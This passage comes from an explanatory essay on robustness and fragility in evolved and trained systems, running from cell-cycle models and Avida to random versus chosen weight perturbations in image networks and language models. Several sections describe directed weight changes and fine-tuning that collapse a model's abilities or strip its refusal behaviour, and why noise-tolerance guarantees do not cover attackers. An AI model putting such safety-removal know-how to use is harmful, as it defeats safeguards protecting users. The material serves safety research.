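This shows that mutation and selection can produce a HOT layout without a designer. But the hares are fragile to rare sparks for a different reason than in Carlson and Doyle's original argument. The tortoises are the forests that maximize average yield, and rare sparks don't wipe them out. The hares have even less protection against rare sparks than that optimum requires, like the proportional split in the two-hazard example. Natural selection can hardly avoid this underprotection, because it acts only on events that have already happened.

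The near-extinctions also depend on every hare receiving the same spark. If each of 950 hares received its own spark, about two per generation would be hit in the lower right quarter, and the rest would continue as before.

Zhou and colleagues briefly describe a variant that comes closer to comparing degrees of tuning, and in it the forests more closely tuned to common sparks were more fragile to rare ones. Where sparks were evenly spread, forests evolved a roughly uniform grid of firebreaks and almost never suffered large extinctions. Where sparks were uneven, forests became specialists, which did better there until a rare spark killed them all. Generalists that had migrated in then took over and gradually became specialists too.

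Zhou and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened on Earth. Microbes that live deep underground are largely protected from meteor impacts, and some may even benefit from them. Once large impacts became rare, species that could not survive one could spread over the surface. On this view, the impacts caused mass extinctions partly because they were rare. This is speculation, but it fits a review of the fossil record they cite, which found that specialized species are more prone to extinction.

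*Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* describes the same process within one lifetime. In its model, the body has limited room for immune cells. Each infection replaces some "naive" cells, which can respond to new germs, with memory cells tuned to germs the body has already encountered. At first this reduces the average harm from infections, but as naive cells become scarce, infections by new germs do more damage and the average harm eventually rises. The paper attributes this to overspecialization, since no cell in the model gets worse with age, though it notes that deterioration may also contribute in real bodies. The result depends on the limit on cells, just as HOT's allocation argument depends on scarce protection.

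### Fragile steps in the cell cycle

In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) looked for HOT in the cell cycle, in which a cell grows, copies its DNA and divides. They reasoned that if the cycle is a HOT system, its most fragile steps should often be the ones that go wrong in cancer, and drugs aimed at those steps should be especially effective.

They used three published models, each a set of equations for how protein concentrations change. One model covers the decision to start copying DNA, another covers the halt after DNA damage, and the third covers the whole cell cycle. They generated 500 random versions of each of the two smaller models and 150 of the largest, typically changing every parameter by up to a factor of ten. For each version, they calculated how strongly a small change in each parameter would affect the protein concentrations, then averaged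 the results. This method is called Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis.

In the DNA-damage model, 13 of the 40 parameters accounted for 95% of the total sensitivity, compared with 29 of 44 in the model of DNA copying and 57 of 74 in the model of the whole cycle. If all parameters mattered equally, reaching 95% would take 38, 42 and 71 parameters. Sensitivity is therefore clearly concentrated in the DNA-damage model but much less so in the other two.

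The most sensitive steps in the smaller models involved the proteins CDC25 and cyclin E, and a complex of cyclin B with the enzyme CDK1. Drug developers were already working on all three. Flavopiridol, a drug that blocks several enzymes in CDK1's family, was in 52 active early-stage trials. The ranking of the steps barely depended on the size of the random changes. Nayak and colleagues took this to suggest that the wiring of the network matters more than the exact rates of its reactions.

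Nayak and colleagues call their comparison with the medical literature "anecdotal". A drug trial shows that someone thought a target was promising, which is weaker evidence than a drug that works. They also did not count how many drugs target the steps that their models ranked as robust. Well-studied proteins are likely to appear in both models and drug trials, so some overlap between fragile steps and drug targets would occur even if fragility were irrelevant.

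The study also perturbed models rather than cells, and its results don't fully match experiments on mice. The complex of cyclin E with the enzyme CDK2 ranked among the most fragile parts of the DNA-copying model, yet mice without CDK2 were born healthy. Mice missing either of their two cyclin E genes also showed no obvious harm, though those missing both died before birth. Nayak and colleagues suggest that other proteins may compensate, which the simplified models would miss.

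Even if the models were accurate, they would not show that selection caused the fragility, because almost any network of reactions has some steps that matter more than others. A stronger test would compare the real network with random networks of the same size, to see whether the real one is both more stable under common disturbances and more dependent on a few steps.

### Survival of the flattest

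Mutations change an organism's own parts, usually at random. When mutations are frequent, selection can favour organisms that tolerate them. Biologists have studied this tolerance, called mutational robustness, in Avida, a simulated world whose "digital organisms" are short programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors. The programs compete for space and processor time, so those that copy faster tend to spread.

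Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, evolved 40 pairs of populations. The two populations in each pair shared an ancestor, and one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common genotype from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its high-mutation counterpart. They then made the two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower genotype won once the mutation rate was high enough.

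A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a genotype makes *w* copies of itself per unit of time, each copy has *U* mutations on average, and a share *h* of possible mutations is fatal while the rest have no effect. About *e*^(−*Uh*) of the copies then survive, so the genotype spreads at *w* × *e*^(−*Uh*). Suppose also that a fast-copying genotype has *w* = 1.5 and *h* = 0.7, and a slow-copying one has *w* = 1 and *h* = 0.4. With an average of 0.5 mutations per copy, the fast-copying genotype spreads at 1.06 and the slow-copying one at 0.82. With an average of 2, the rates are 0.37 and 0.45, so the slow-copying genotype outcompetes the fast-copying one.

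The name "survival of the flattest" comes from picturing fitness as a landscape. The fast-replicating genotypes sit on high, narrow peaks, where most mutations sharply reduce fitness. The slower ones sit on lower, flatter peaks, much like the flat minima of a neural network's loss. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* points out that the flattest are still the fittest, because mutational robustness is a component of fitness when mutations are common.

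Later experiments extended the work to phage, viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*. But flat populations do not always win, even at high mutation rates. In simulations of replicating sequences, *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* matched flat populations against steep ones that replicated at a comparable overall rate. The steep population won in every case but one, where it was already close to the highest mutation rate it could withstand.

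### What the average over mutations leaves out

These competitions test how well a lineage copes on average with random mutations, not with mutations chosen for their effect. The calculation above uses only the share of mutations that are fatal. To learn whether flat organisms have specific weak points, we need to look at the mutations individually.

Franklin, LaBar and Adami (2019), in *Mapping the Peaks*, repeated the Avida experiment and compared the effects of mutations in fit and flat genotypes. Flat genotypes had fewer mutations that were harmful but survivable, and more that had no effect. They also had more lethal mutations, which surprised the researchers. The pattern held for combinations of up to four mutations.

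When mutation rates are high, a population can benefit if a larger share of mutations are lethal. A mutant that cannot reproduce disappears at once, while a slightly damaged one leaves damaged descendants that compete for space. Franklin and colleagues conclude that populations become robust by minimizing the harmful variation that can be inherited. Selection for tolerance of random mutation helped these populations maintain their average fitness, but it also gave individual organisms more weak points where a single change could kill them.

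This isn't a general rule. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* also simulated evolution at a high mutation rate, using neural networks that copy themselves. Lethal mutations became rarer over time, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. Selection can apparently produce mutational robustness in either way.

The same average can also hide different kinds of robustness. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami evolved 100 small Avida populations (100 organisms each) and 100 large ones (10,000 each) for 100,000 generations. They then tested all 1,250 possible single mutations of the most common genotype in each population. The average mutant kept about 61% of its parent's fitness in both groups, but the individual effects differed, as the medians in the table show.

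| Effect of a single mutation | Small populations | Large populations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Reduces fitness by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Reduces fitness by 5% or more, but not lethal | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |

Few of the possible mutations in genotypes from small populations were slightly harmful, the kind that matters most when survival depends largely on chance. When LaBar and Adami placed both kinds of genotype in populations of 50 for 1,000 generations, those from small populations typically lost 1% of their fitness and those from large populations lost 6%. The small-population genotypes had more mutations with large but survivable effects. However, the last two rows add up to about 41% for small populations and 42% for large ones, so becoming robust to chance losses did not make serious damage more likely overall.

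In both groups, about a third of single mutations were lethal. Someone who knew the genome could therefore kill either kind of organism with one chosen mutation, while a random mutation would kill it only about one time in three. This gap between random and targeted mutations existed whether or not the population had evolved to withstand random losses.

Some evidence from living cells suggests that fitness and mutational robustness conflict. Johnson, Martsul and colleagues (2019) measured the effects of hundreds of insertion mutations in a panel of yeast strains. The mutations did more harm on average in fitter strains, and their effects varied more, because many individual mutations were more harmful in faster-growing strains. In the yeast study discussed earlier, faster-growing yeast tended to have steadier growth across environments. Together, these results would fit HOT's pattern of robustness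 to ordinary conditions and fragility to internal flaws, though they come from different sets of strains. A simpler explanation is that a mutation does less harm to a strain if the pathway it damages already works badly.

The conflict between speed and mutational robustness may also be avoidable. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* simulated organisms whose genes affect their traits indirectly. When genes interacted less with one another and each influenced fewer traits, the organisms tolerated mutations better without giving up speed, and populations could stay on a high, narrow fitness peak that they would otherwise have lost.

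### Protection that lets parts decay

In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2007) describes another way selection can produce fragility. He models an organism with two traits, one that performs a task and one that shields this performance from disturbances. More disturbance favours a stronger shield. But when the shield is strong, flaws in the first trait do little harm, so selection no longer keeps that trait in good condition, and a version that works less well but needs fewer resources often replaces it. Frank calls this the "paradox of robustness".

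For example, suppose that each failure of a component lowers an organism's fitness by 100 units, and that the upkeep needed to limit the failure rate to *f* lowers it by 0.01/*f* units. The total expected loss, 100*f* + 0.01/*f*, is smallest at a failure rate of 1%, where it is 2 units. If a backup then evolves that reduces the loss from each failure to 1 unit, the best failure rate rises to 10% and the total loss falls to 0.2. If the component evolves to that rate and the backup later breaks, the loss jumps to 10.1, about five times what it was before the backup existed. If the component had kept its 1% failure rate, the loss would only have returned to 2.

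The decay is still beneficial on average if the backup is broken less than about 9% of the time, ignoring the backup's upkeep. Natural selection would therefore favour the decay, and the organism would seem healthier than its ancestors until the backup failed. In HOT's forest, large cells show where a fire would do the most damage, but in the organism the backup hides the fragility by masking the component's failures.

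*Evolution of Robustness and Cellular Stochasticity of Gene Expression* describes how this could repeat. After the components decay, new protective mechanisms evolve on top of the old ones, and the components beneath come to need even fewer resources and become even less reliable. According to *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), the process may also be hard to reverse, since an organism can't easily discard its protection once its components depend on it.

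In *Evolutionary design of regulatory control. II*, Frank (2019) later applied the idea to feedback control, predicting that systems with error-correcting feedback will evolve components that perform worse and vary more, both genetically and in how they behave. This suggests a test separate from Bode's integral, which does not predict that a loop's parts will deteriorate.

The theory's main weakness is that it has few clear biological examples. To find one, a researcher would have to trace when a protective mechanism appeared and show that the components declined afterwards. Frank's best case, in *Robustness and complexity* (2023), comes from data storage. When a system spreads data over several hard drives so that it can survive losing one, its owner can use cheaper drives that fail more often. A direct biological test would be to disable a protective mechanism and check whether the organism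 does worse than a close relative that never had it.

Frank has suggested that the same thing might happen in other design processes, including gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* calls this speculative. Frank also notes that costs are more pervasive in biological evolution than in computer simulations of it. In the example above, selection would not favor a less reliable component if reliability had no cost, although random changes could still damage the component if nothing selected against them.

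### Different parts that can do the same job

Engineers often protect a system by adding identical spares, whereas organisms frequently rely on different parts that can replace one another in some conditions, a property biologists call degeneracy. For example, cells can break down glucose by glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway, which have different overall effects but can substitute for each other if necessary. Degeneracy might also explain why mice can live without CDK2.

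Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, argues that this kind of overlap is a major source of robustness in living things. One reason is that spare capacity can move between tasks. For example, 36 workers might cover three tasks, A, B and C, each of which normally needs 10 workers. If 12 can do only A, 12 only B and 12 only C, the system fails as soon as A needs 13. If instead 12 can do A or B, 12 can do B or C, and 12 can do C or A, the system can meet a demand of 16 for A, because workers from C can replace those who leave B for A.

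The overlap also protects against targeted losses. An attacker can cause a shortage among the specialists by removing three workers who do A, but has to remove seven workers, whichever ones they choose, when skills overlap. Both systems have the same number of workers, so the overlap seems to add robustness without a matching fragility.

That conclusion assumes that versatile workers are as good at each task as specialists. If they were 10% slower, losing any three would cause a shortage, so they would be no harder to attack than the specialists. They would also withstand random losses less well, because the specialists could lose three random workers without a shortage about 91% of the time. Whether degeneracy requires few extra resources therefore depends on how much efficiency a part loses by being able to do more than one job.

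Whitacre's evidence comes largely from simulations. In one, organisms with duplicate proteins tolerated mutations well but could evolve few new traits. Organisms whose proteins had partly overlapping functions did exceptionally well at both, even with the same total set of protein functions. They were also more robust to mutations than one would expect if proteins only compensated for those whose functions overlapped with their own. This counts against the idea that an organism must give up adaptability to become robust to mutations, but it is weak evidence about changes that someone chooses for their effect.

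Degeneracy could help with two of the problems described earlier. A backup computer that worked differently from the Ariane 5's main one would have been less likely to share its software fault. Parts with overlapping functions may also resist the decay that Frank describes. A pure duplicate can deteriorate without much harm while the original works, but a part that also has its own job remains under selection to do that job well. Its ability to stand in for another part could still decay if the two jobs depend on different features and the other part rarely fails.

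## How random and directed changes to a neural network's weights differ

In Avida, two groups of organisms tolerated the average mutation equally well but differed in how many mutations slightly reduced their fitness. Similarly, we may learn little about the worst change of a given size to a neural network's weights from the average effect of random changes of that size. For a neural network, we can calculate how much the average and worst effects can differ.

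### Average curvature and worst curvature

At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, so the cost of a small step depends on the curvature. For a network with *d* weights, the Hessian, *H*, is a *d*-by-*d* matrix that contains all the curvatures. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the slope along weight *i* changes as weight *j* moves. If *δ* is a small step (a list of *d* changes to the weights), the loss rises by about

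½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*.

This becomes simpler if we describe the step using the Hessian's eigenvectors, which are *d* perpendicular directions along which the curvatures act separately. The curvature along direction *i* is its eigenvalue, *λᵢ*. If the step moves a distance *cᵢ* along each of these directions, the loss rises by

½(*λ*₁*c*₁² + *λ*₂*c*₂² + … ),

with one term for each of the *d* directions. As with the linear classifier, the squared distances add up to *r*², where *r* is the length of the step, and for a random step each is *r*²/*d* on average. The mean rise for a random step is therefore

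*r*² × trace(*H*)/(2*d*),

where the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The worst step puts its whole length along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, *λ*ₘₐₓ, which raises the loss by

*r*² × *λ*ₘₐₓ/2.

The worst step thus raises the loss *d* × *λ*ₘₐₓ/trace(*H*) times as much as a random step does on average. If no eigenvalue is negative, this ratio is between 1 and *d*.

Suppose a network has a million weights and its Hessian has a trace of 100. The table shows how much the loss rises after a step of length 1, for four ways of dividing that curvature among the directions. The variation is the standard deviation of the rise as a percentage of its mean.

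| How the directions share the curvature | Largest eigenvalue | Mean rise, random step | Variation among random steps | Rise, worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 equally | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | None | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 equally, the rest none | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 4.5% | 0.05 |
| One has 1%, the rest share 99% | 1 | 0.00005 | 1.4% | 0.5 |
| One has all of it | 100 | 0.00005 | 141% | 50 |

The mean rise is the same in every row, but the worst step causes a rise a million times larger in the last row than in the first. Someone who adds noise to the weights and averages the results therefore can't tell these networks apart. Measuring how much the results vary would identify the last network but could be misleading for the others. The results vary less in the third row than in the second, even though the worst step causes a rise ten times larger.

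These formulas hold only for steps short enough that the curvature barely changes, so a rise of 50 is an illustration rather than a realistic forecast. They still show that "flat minimum" is ambiguous, because a minimum is flat on average if the trace is small compared with the number of weights, but flat in the worst direction only if the largest eigenvalue is small.

Experimenters often describe noise by its standard deviation on each weight, *σ*, instead of by its total length. The length is then about *σ*√*d*, so the mean rise is *σ*² × trace(*H*)/2.

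### How concentrated the curvature is

Neural networks resemble the lower rows of the table more than the first row. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived the eigenvalues for linear networks, which only multiply and add. They used an approximation to the Hessian that becomes more accurate as the loss falls. A linear network with 100 inputs, 1,000 units in its middle layer and 10 outputs has 110,000 weights, but at most 1,000 of its eigenvalues can differ from zero. Even if those 1,000 were all equal, the worst step would raise the loss 110 times as much as the average random one. Singh and colleagues point out that this fits earlier measurements on trained networks, where most eigenvalues were close to zero.

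Their formulas also imply that average curvature can fall while worst curvature rises. Suppose a two-layer linear network fits its data perfectly, its inputs are standardized and uncorrelated, and its two layers have matching strength. Its largest eigenvalue is then 2√*a*, where *a* is the share of examples in the most common class, and its trace is proportional to the sum of the square roots of all the classes' shares. With ten equally common classes, the largest eigenvalue is 0.63. With one class that has 55% of the examples and nine that have 5% each, the largest eigenvalue is 1.48, but the trace is 13% lower. Random noise would therefore raise the loss slightly less in the network trained on the uneven data, but the worst step of the same size would raise it 2.3 times as much.

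This compares two data sets, so it doesn't show that making a network tolerate noise on a given task makes it more fragile. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the prediction about class shares held roughly for a nonlinear network, but it failed when they used raw inputs instead of standardized ones.

### A chosen step in two image networks

*Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks* (Raghavan, Li and Thomson, 2020) compares random and directed changes to the weights of two networks. One is VGG-11, which sorts photographs into ten classes, and the other is a smaller network that reads handwritten digits.

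They chose their steps by looking at the network's outputs instead of its loss. The Jacobian, *J*, is the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each weight. A small step *δ* changes the outputs by about *Jδ*, and the squared size of that change is *δ*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jδ*. This has the same form as the formula for the loss, so the results for average and worst steps also apply here, apart from a factor of two. The squared change in outputs is also closely related to the loss itself, since *J*ᵀ*J* is, up to a constant, the approximation that Singh and colleagues used for the Hessian.

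| Network | Original accuracy | After each of 1,000 random steps of length 1 | After one chosen step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, photographs | 91% | 88–91% | 13% |
| Digit network | 98% | 97.2–97.6% | 70% |

Guessing among ten classes would give VGG-11 about 10% accuracy, so the chosen step destroyed nearly everything it had learned. Raghavan and colleagues call a direction vulnerable if its eigenvalue is above 0.001. Fewer than one direction in 10,000 was vulnerable in VGG-11, and fewer than one in 1,000 in the digit network.

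Testing more random steps would hardly have helped to find the damaging step. The digit network has about 266,000 weights, so a random step of length 1 typically moves about 1/516 along any particular direction. Fewer than one in 10²² random steps would move ten times that far in the damaging direction, and even those would typically go only about 2% as far in that direction as the damaging step does.

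*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) limits how far each weight may move, rather than the total length of the change as above, and distinguishes the worst such change from random ones. It analyzes how far a change can shift the margin, the difference between the network's scores for two classes. If only the last layer's weights change, each by at most *ε*, the margin can shift by up to 2*ε* times the sum of the signals entering that layer.

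For example, suppose 5,000 signals of size 1 enter the last layer. The margin depends on 10,000 weights, 5,000 for each class. If someone moves them all the helpful way for one class, the margin shifts by 10,000*ε*. If each weight moves up or down by *ε* at random, the shifts mostly cancel, leaving about 100*ε*. (Attackers can also flip the stored bits that encode weights, as Tsai and colleagues note.)

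In the networks that Tsai and colleagues study, the signals can't be negative, so this one change favours the same class whatever the input. VGG-11 failed in a similar way, labelling most photographs as automobiles after the chosen step. Raghavan and colleagues did not establish whether it failed for the same reason.

### Basins in language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights each: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model. They tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, measuring safety by whether the model refused harmful requests. They moved the weights away from their trained values in a random direction and recorded the scores at each distance.

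With random noise of up to 0.0015 on each weight, Qwen2.5-7B roughly kept its scores of 84% in mathematics and 76% in general knowledge. With more noise, its performance collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the region of stable performance a basin, and report that different random directions gave nearly identical results.

The basin's floor is flatter for some abilities than for others. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 88% to 80% as the noise rose to 0.003, then to 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. In the Mistral model, the basin for safety was much narrower than the one for general knowledge, while in the other two models they were about the same size.

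Chen and colleagues then used training steps to search for the most damaging direction of the same length as the random ones. In all three models, every ability collapsed along the direction they found. Scores had already reached their lowest point at the smallest distance plotted, so the collapse happens before that distance, but the experiment doesn't show how much before. The search may also have missed an even more damaging direction.

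Other directed changes can be milder. Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights along directions in which fine-tuning had shifted them, and the effect depended on the fine-tuning data. One direction had much the same effect as a random one, while another quickly destroyed the model's safety but left its other abilities intact.

#### What a test of random directions can establish

A model with billions of weights can be changed in far more directions than anyone can test, so Chen and colleagues estimated the share of directions that are harmless from a sample. They drew 100,000 samples and counted how often Qwen2.5-7B's safety score stayed at its best value. They then used the Clopper-Pearson method to turn this count into a lower bound on the true share. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01, and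 more than 65% at 0.02.

These noise levels are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Its description of the test gives a maximum of 0.003, and in its raw scores safety stays perfect only up to 0.001. The test is therefore better evidence that most directions are alike than of the basin's width.

The method also can't rule out rare directions that do great damage. If all 100,000 samples had passed, it would have shown that at least 99.995% of directions were harmless. That would still allow one harmful direction in about 19,000, and the most damaging directions in the digit network are much rarer than that. A larger sample would bring the bound closer to 100% but wouldn't reveal what happens in the worst direction.

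#### Scores can stay flat while the loss rises

The basins appear when each answer is scored as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the correct text, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. An earlier study that used probabilities also found that performance declined gradually.

The curvature formulas describe only the loss, and a model's score can stay the same even when its loss rises. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 90%, and noise lowers this to 60%. The loss on that word, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. But the correct word is still the most likely one, so a model that always picks the most likely word gives the same answer.

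Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold effect does not fully explain the basins. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack into a government database, then repeated the request with nine different sets of random noise added to the weights. The model always picked the most likely next word, so any change in its reply came from the noise. The wording changed, sometimes considerably, but the model refused every time. This suggests that a network's behaviour can persist under noise that changes its wording, though this example covers only one request.

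The formulas also assume that training has reached a minimum. Chen and colleagues accept that language models have not reached one, and that some of their eigenvalues are probably negative. If the loss still slopes, a directed step can follow the slope uphill, while random steps up and down it cancel on average. Negative eigenvalues also offset positive ones in the trace. A network with one eigenvalue of 100, one of −100 and the rest zero would show no average rise in loss under random noise, although a unit step in the worst direction would still raise the loss by 50.

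#### Larger models

Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found wider basins in the larger models. The smallest model had no clear basin. The largest model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's when measured by the amount of noise added to each weight. It was about four times as wide when measured by the total length of the change across all weights, because the largest model has more weights.

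There are two possible explanations. Larger models may have smaller traces, which would reduce the mean rise in the loss for a given amount of noise on each weight. Or their answers may stay correct despite a larger rise in the loss, for example because they already give correct words a higher probability. The landscapes don't distinguish between these explanations, and neither implies that larger models have a smaller largest eigenvalue. The comparison of model sizes covers only random directions, so it doesn't show whether larger models also tolerate directed changes better.

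### Are the neighbours in a basin equivalent?

A flat score might mean that every model in the basin behaves in nearly the same way, or that the models differ in ways that average out. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) argues that they differ. Gan and Isola made 500 altered copies of each Qwen2.5 model they tested by adding random noise of 0.001 to its weights. On grade-school mathematics problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the 0.5-billion-weight model to 64% for the 32-billion-weight one. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

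They also ranked 500 altered copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding, chemistry and putting stories in order. The larger the model, the less a copy's rank on one task predicted its rank on another. Gan and Isola conclude that large models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, each better than the original at some tasks and worse at others.

This could happen even at a flat minimum, because the loss in a model's initial training is an average over many kinds of text. If a step lowers the loss on mathematics by 0.1 and raises it by 0.1 on an equal amount of chemistry, the average stays the same. A noise test that used only the average would miss both changes.

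However, these results would look similar if the copies were equally good and differed only by luck. If noise changed which questions a model got right but helped as often as it harmed, slightly more than half of the copies would match or beat the original. Gan and Isola found 60–64% for the largest model, which is not far from that. The copies' rankings on different tasks would also be unrelated, because luck on one task wouldn't predict luck on another. The clearest result is therefore that noise of this size nearly always made small models worse.

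Better evidence for specialists comes from selecting copies and testing them on new questions. Gan and Isola generated 5,000 copies, kept the 50 that did best on 200 practice questions, and let them vote on each answer. This often matched or beat standard methods of further training. For a 1.5-billion-weight model, even the best single copy clearly beat the original. Some of the improvement was superficial. On the grade-school problems, the vote of a 3-billion-weight model's copies was right 86.7% of the time. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original had answered correctly in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions that it had got wrong. (Their code accidentally reused some of the noise, but a check with fully independent noise gave a similar result.)

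Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains, then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. For each copy, they added a fixed set of random numbers to the model's scores for possible next words, so the copy always slightly favoured some words. They then selected copies and let them vote as before. With the same number of copies, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. On Countdown, voting among 50 randomly sampled answers from an unaltered 7-billion-weight model scored 92.1%, about the same as the selected copies with noisy weights (91.7%). Selection made more difference for weaker models.

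Dufour and colleagues also tested individual copies of the 7-billion-weight model on 200 new Countdown questions. The original scored 67.7%, randomly chosen copies averaged 69.4%, and copies that had done best on practice questions averaged 69.7%. The best copy had beaten the original by 11 points on practice questions, but it led by only 2.4 points on the new ones. At this noise level, random neighbours of this model seem to solve Countdown puzzles about equally well, although they often choose different words. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful specialists elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

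They also measured how well a straight-line approximation, the Jacobian times the noise, predicts the effect on word choices. With noise of 0.001, it reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next word. This fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006, about the noise level at which Qwen2.5-7B's coding score reached zero. The two results come from different models, but they suggest that calculations like those of Raghavan and colleagues work well deep inside a basin and poorly near its edge, so researchers have to test how far a language model's weights can move before it fails.

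Selecting the best of many randomly changed copies is a weakly directed change. The best of 5,000 random steps typically goes just under four times as far along a given direction as an ordinary random step. In a model with 7 billion weights, a step of the same length aimed along that direction goes about 84,000 times as far. The small difference between selected and random copies therefore doesn't show what an attacker or a fine-tuning run could do by calculating which way to move the weights.

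## The view that tolerance of weight noise protects against directed changes

Nobody can test every direction in which an attacker might move a language model's weights, but such testing would be unnecessary if tolerance of random noise limited the damage from any change. Chen and colleagues argue that a wide basin, meaning tolerance of large random weight changes, does limit the damage from both ordinary fine-tuning and attacks, so developers should train models to have wider basins. They support this with a mathematical guarantee and experiments on a small language model. Other groups have found training methods that each improve networks' tolerance of both random and directed changes.

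### What averaging over noise guarantees

The guarantee applies to a model's average score under noise, not to the score of the model itself. Suppose a tester adds noise from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* to every weight, scores the model between 0 and 1, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. Call the average score *p*. Fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance *r* in any direction, and the tester measures the average again with the same amount of noise. The new average is at least

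Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A simpler, weaker version of the result limits the fall in the average to about 0.4 × *r*/*σ*. Both versions come from work on changes to a network's inputs, which Chen and colleagues adapted to changes in its weights.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the model, and changing the model's weights shifts the cloud. If the shift is short compared with the cloud's width in that direction, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the two averages cover mostly the same networks. The average score can therefore only change gradually, even if the score jumps sharply from one network to the next.

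In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the networks that work from those that fail, and fine-tuning moves the weights straight toward it. If *p* is 0.9, the boundary is 1.28*σ* away, because a tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. Moving the weights by 1.28*σ* puts the model on the boundary, where half of its noisy copies fail. Moving them twice as far makes 90% of the copies fail.

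For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues report an average safety score of at least 0.9 with *σ* = 0.003, so the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a distance of 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. The model has about 7.6 billion weights, so noise of 0.003 on each has a total length of about 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or 260. (The paper gives 251, which corresponds to 7 billion weights.) The guarantee therefore covers only steps about 68,000 times shorter than the noise the model tolerates.

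The gap is so large because a directed step has to cross only the width of the noise cloud in one direction, about 0.003. Widening the basin doesn't close the gap, because doubling *σ* at the same average score doubles both the guaranteed distance and the length of the noise. A higher average score helps only slightly. Even if the model had passed all of 100,000 tests, the guaranteed distance would be only about 0.012.

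Real fine-tuning moves the weights further than this. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers, the weights moved by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the size of the training steps. The smallest move they report is 0.071, from training on a set of harmful requests. That is 18 times the distance at which the guaranteed score falls to 0.5, and at 0.071 the guaranteed score is practically zero.

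The guarantee also requires someone to add noise to the model after fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could do this, but someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it can leave the noise out, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

Chen and colleagues accept that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, but they argue less formally that benign fine-tuning should do less harm than random noise because it is meant to improve the model. Most of the distances they measured were also well below 251, and the distance between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B was only 26. If the argument is right, the damage from noise gives a practical upper limit on how much a model forgets during benign fine-tuning. The argument doesn't cover attackers, who are not trying to preserve the model's behaviour.

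### Training a language model with weight noise

Each step of weight-noise training adds fresh noise to the weights, calculates a change that would lower the noisy network's loss, and applies that change to the original weights. Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 this way, with noise of 0.01 on each weight. They trained another copy with AdamW, a standard method that adds no noise. They trained both copies on web text for 300,000 steps, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca with AdamW.

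Fine-tuning raised the ordinary model's loss on the original web text from 2.94 to 3.49. The noise-trained model's loss started slightly higher, at 2.97, but rose only to 3.37, an increase about 27% smaller. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points and the noise-trained model's by 4.6. The two models learned the new material at nearly the same rate, so a difference in learning does not explain why the noise-trained model forgot less.

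A second experiment, with 40,000 training steps, added two methods. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) replaces the random noise with a short step chosen to raise the loss, and a form of dropout multiplies the signals inside the network by random factors. The table shows the models' loss on the original web text after random noise and after fine-tuning on computer code. The column headings give the typical change in each weight.

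| Training method | Unchanged | Random noise, 0.035 | Code, 0.0001 | Code, 0.00035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 5.04 | 8.07 |
| Weak dropout | 3.06 | 4.97 | 7.05 | 11.72 |
| Strong dropout | 3.23 | 3.72 | 3.81 | 7.87 |
| SAM, longer step | 3.08 | 5.01 | 3.21 | 5.55 |
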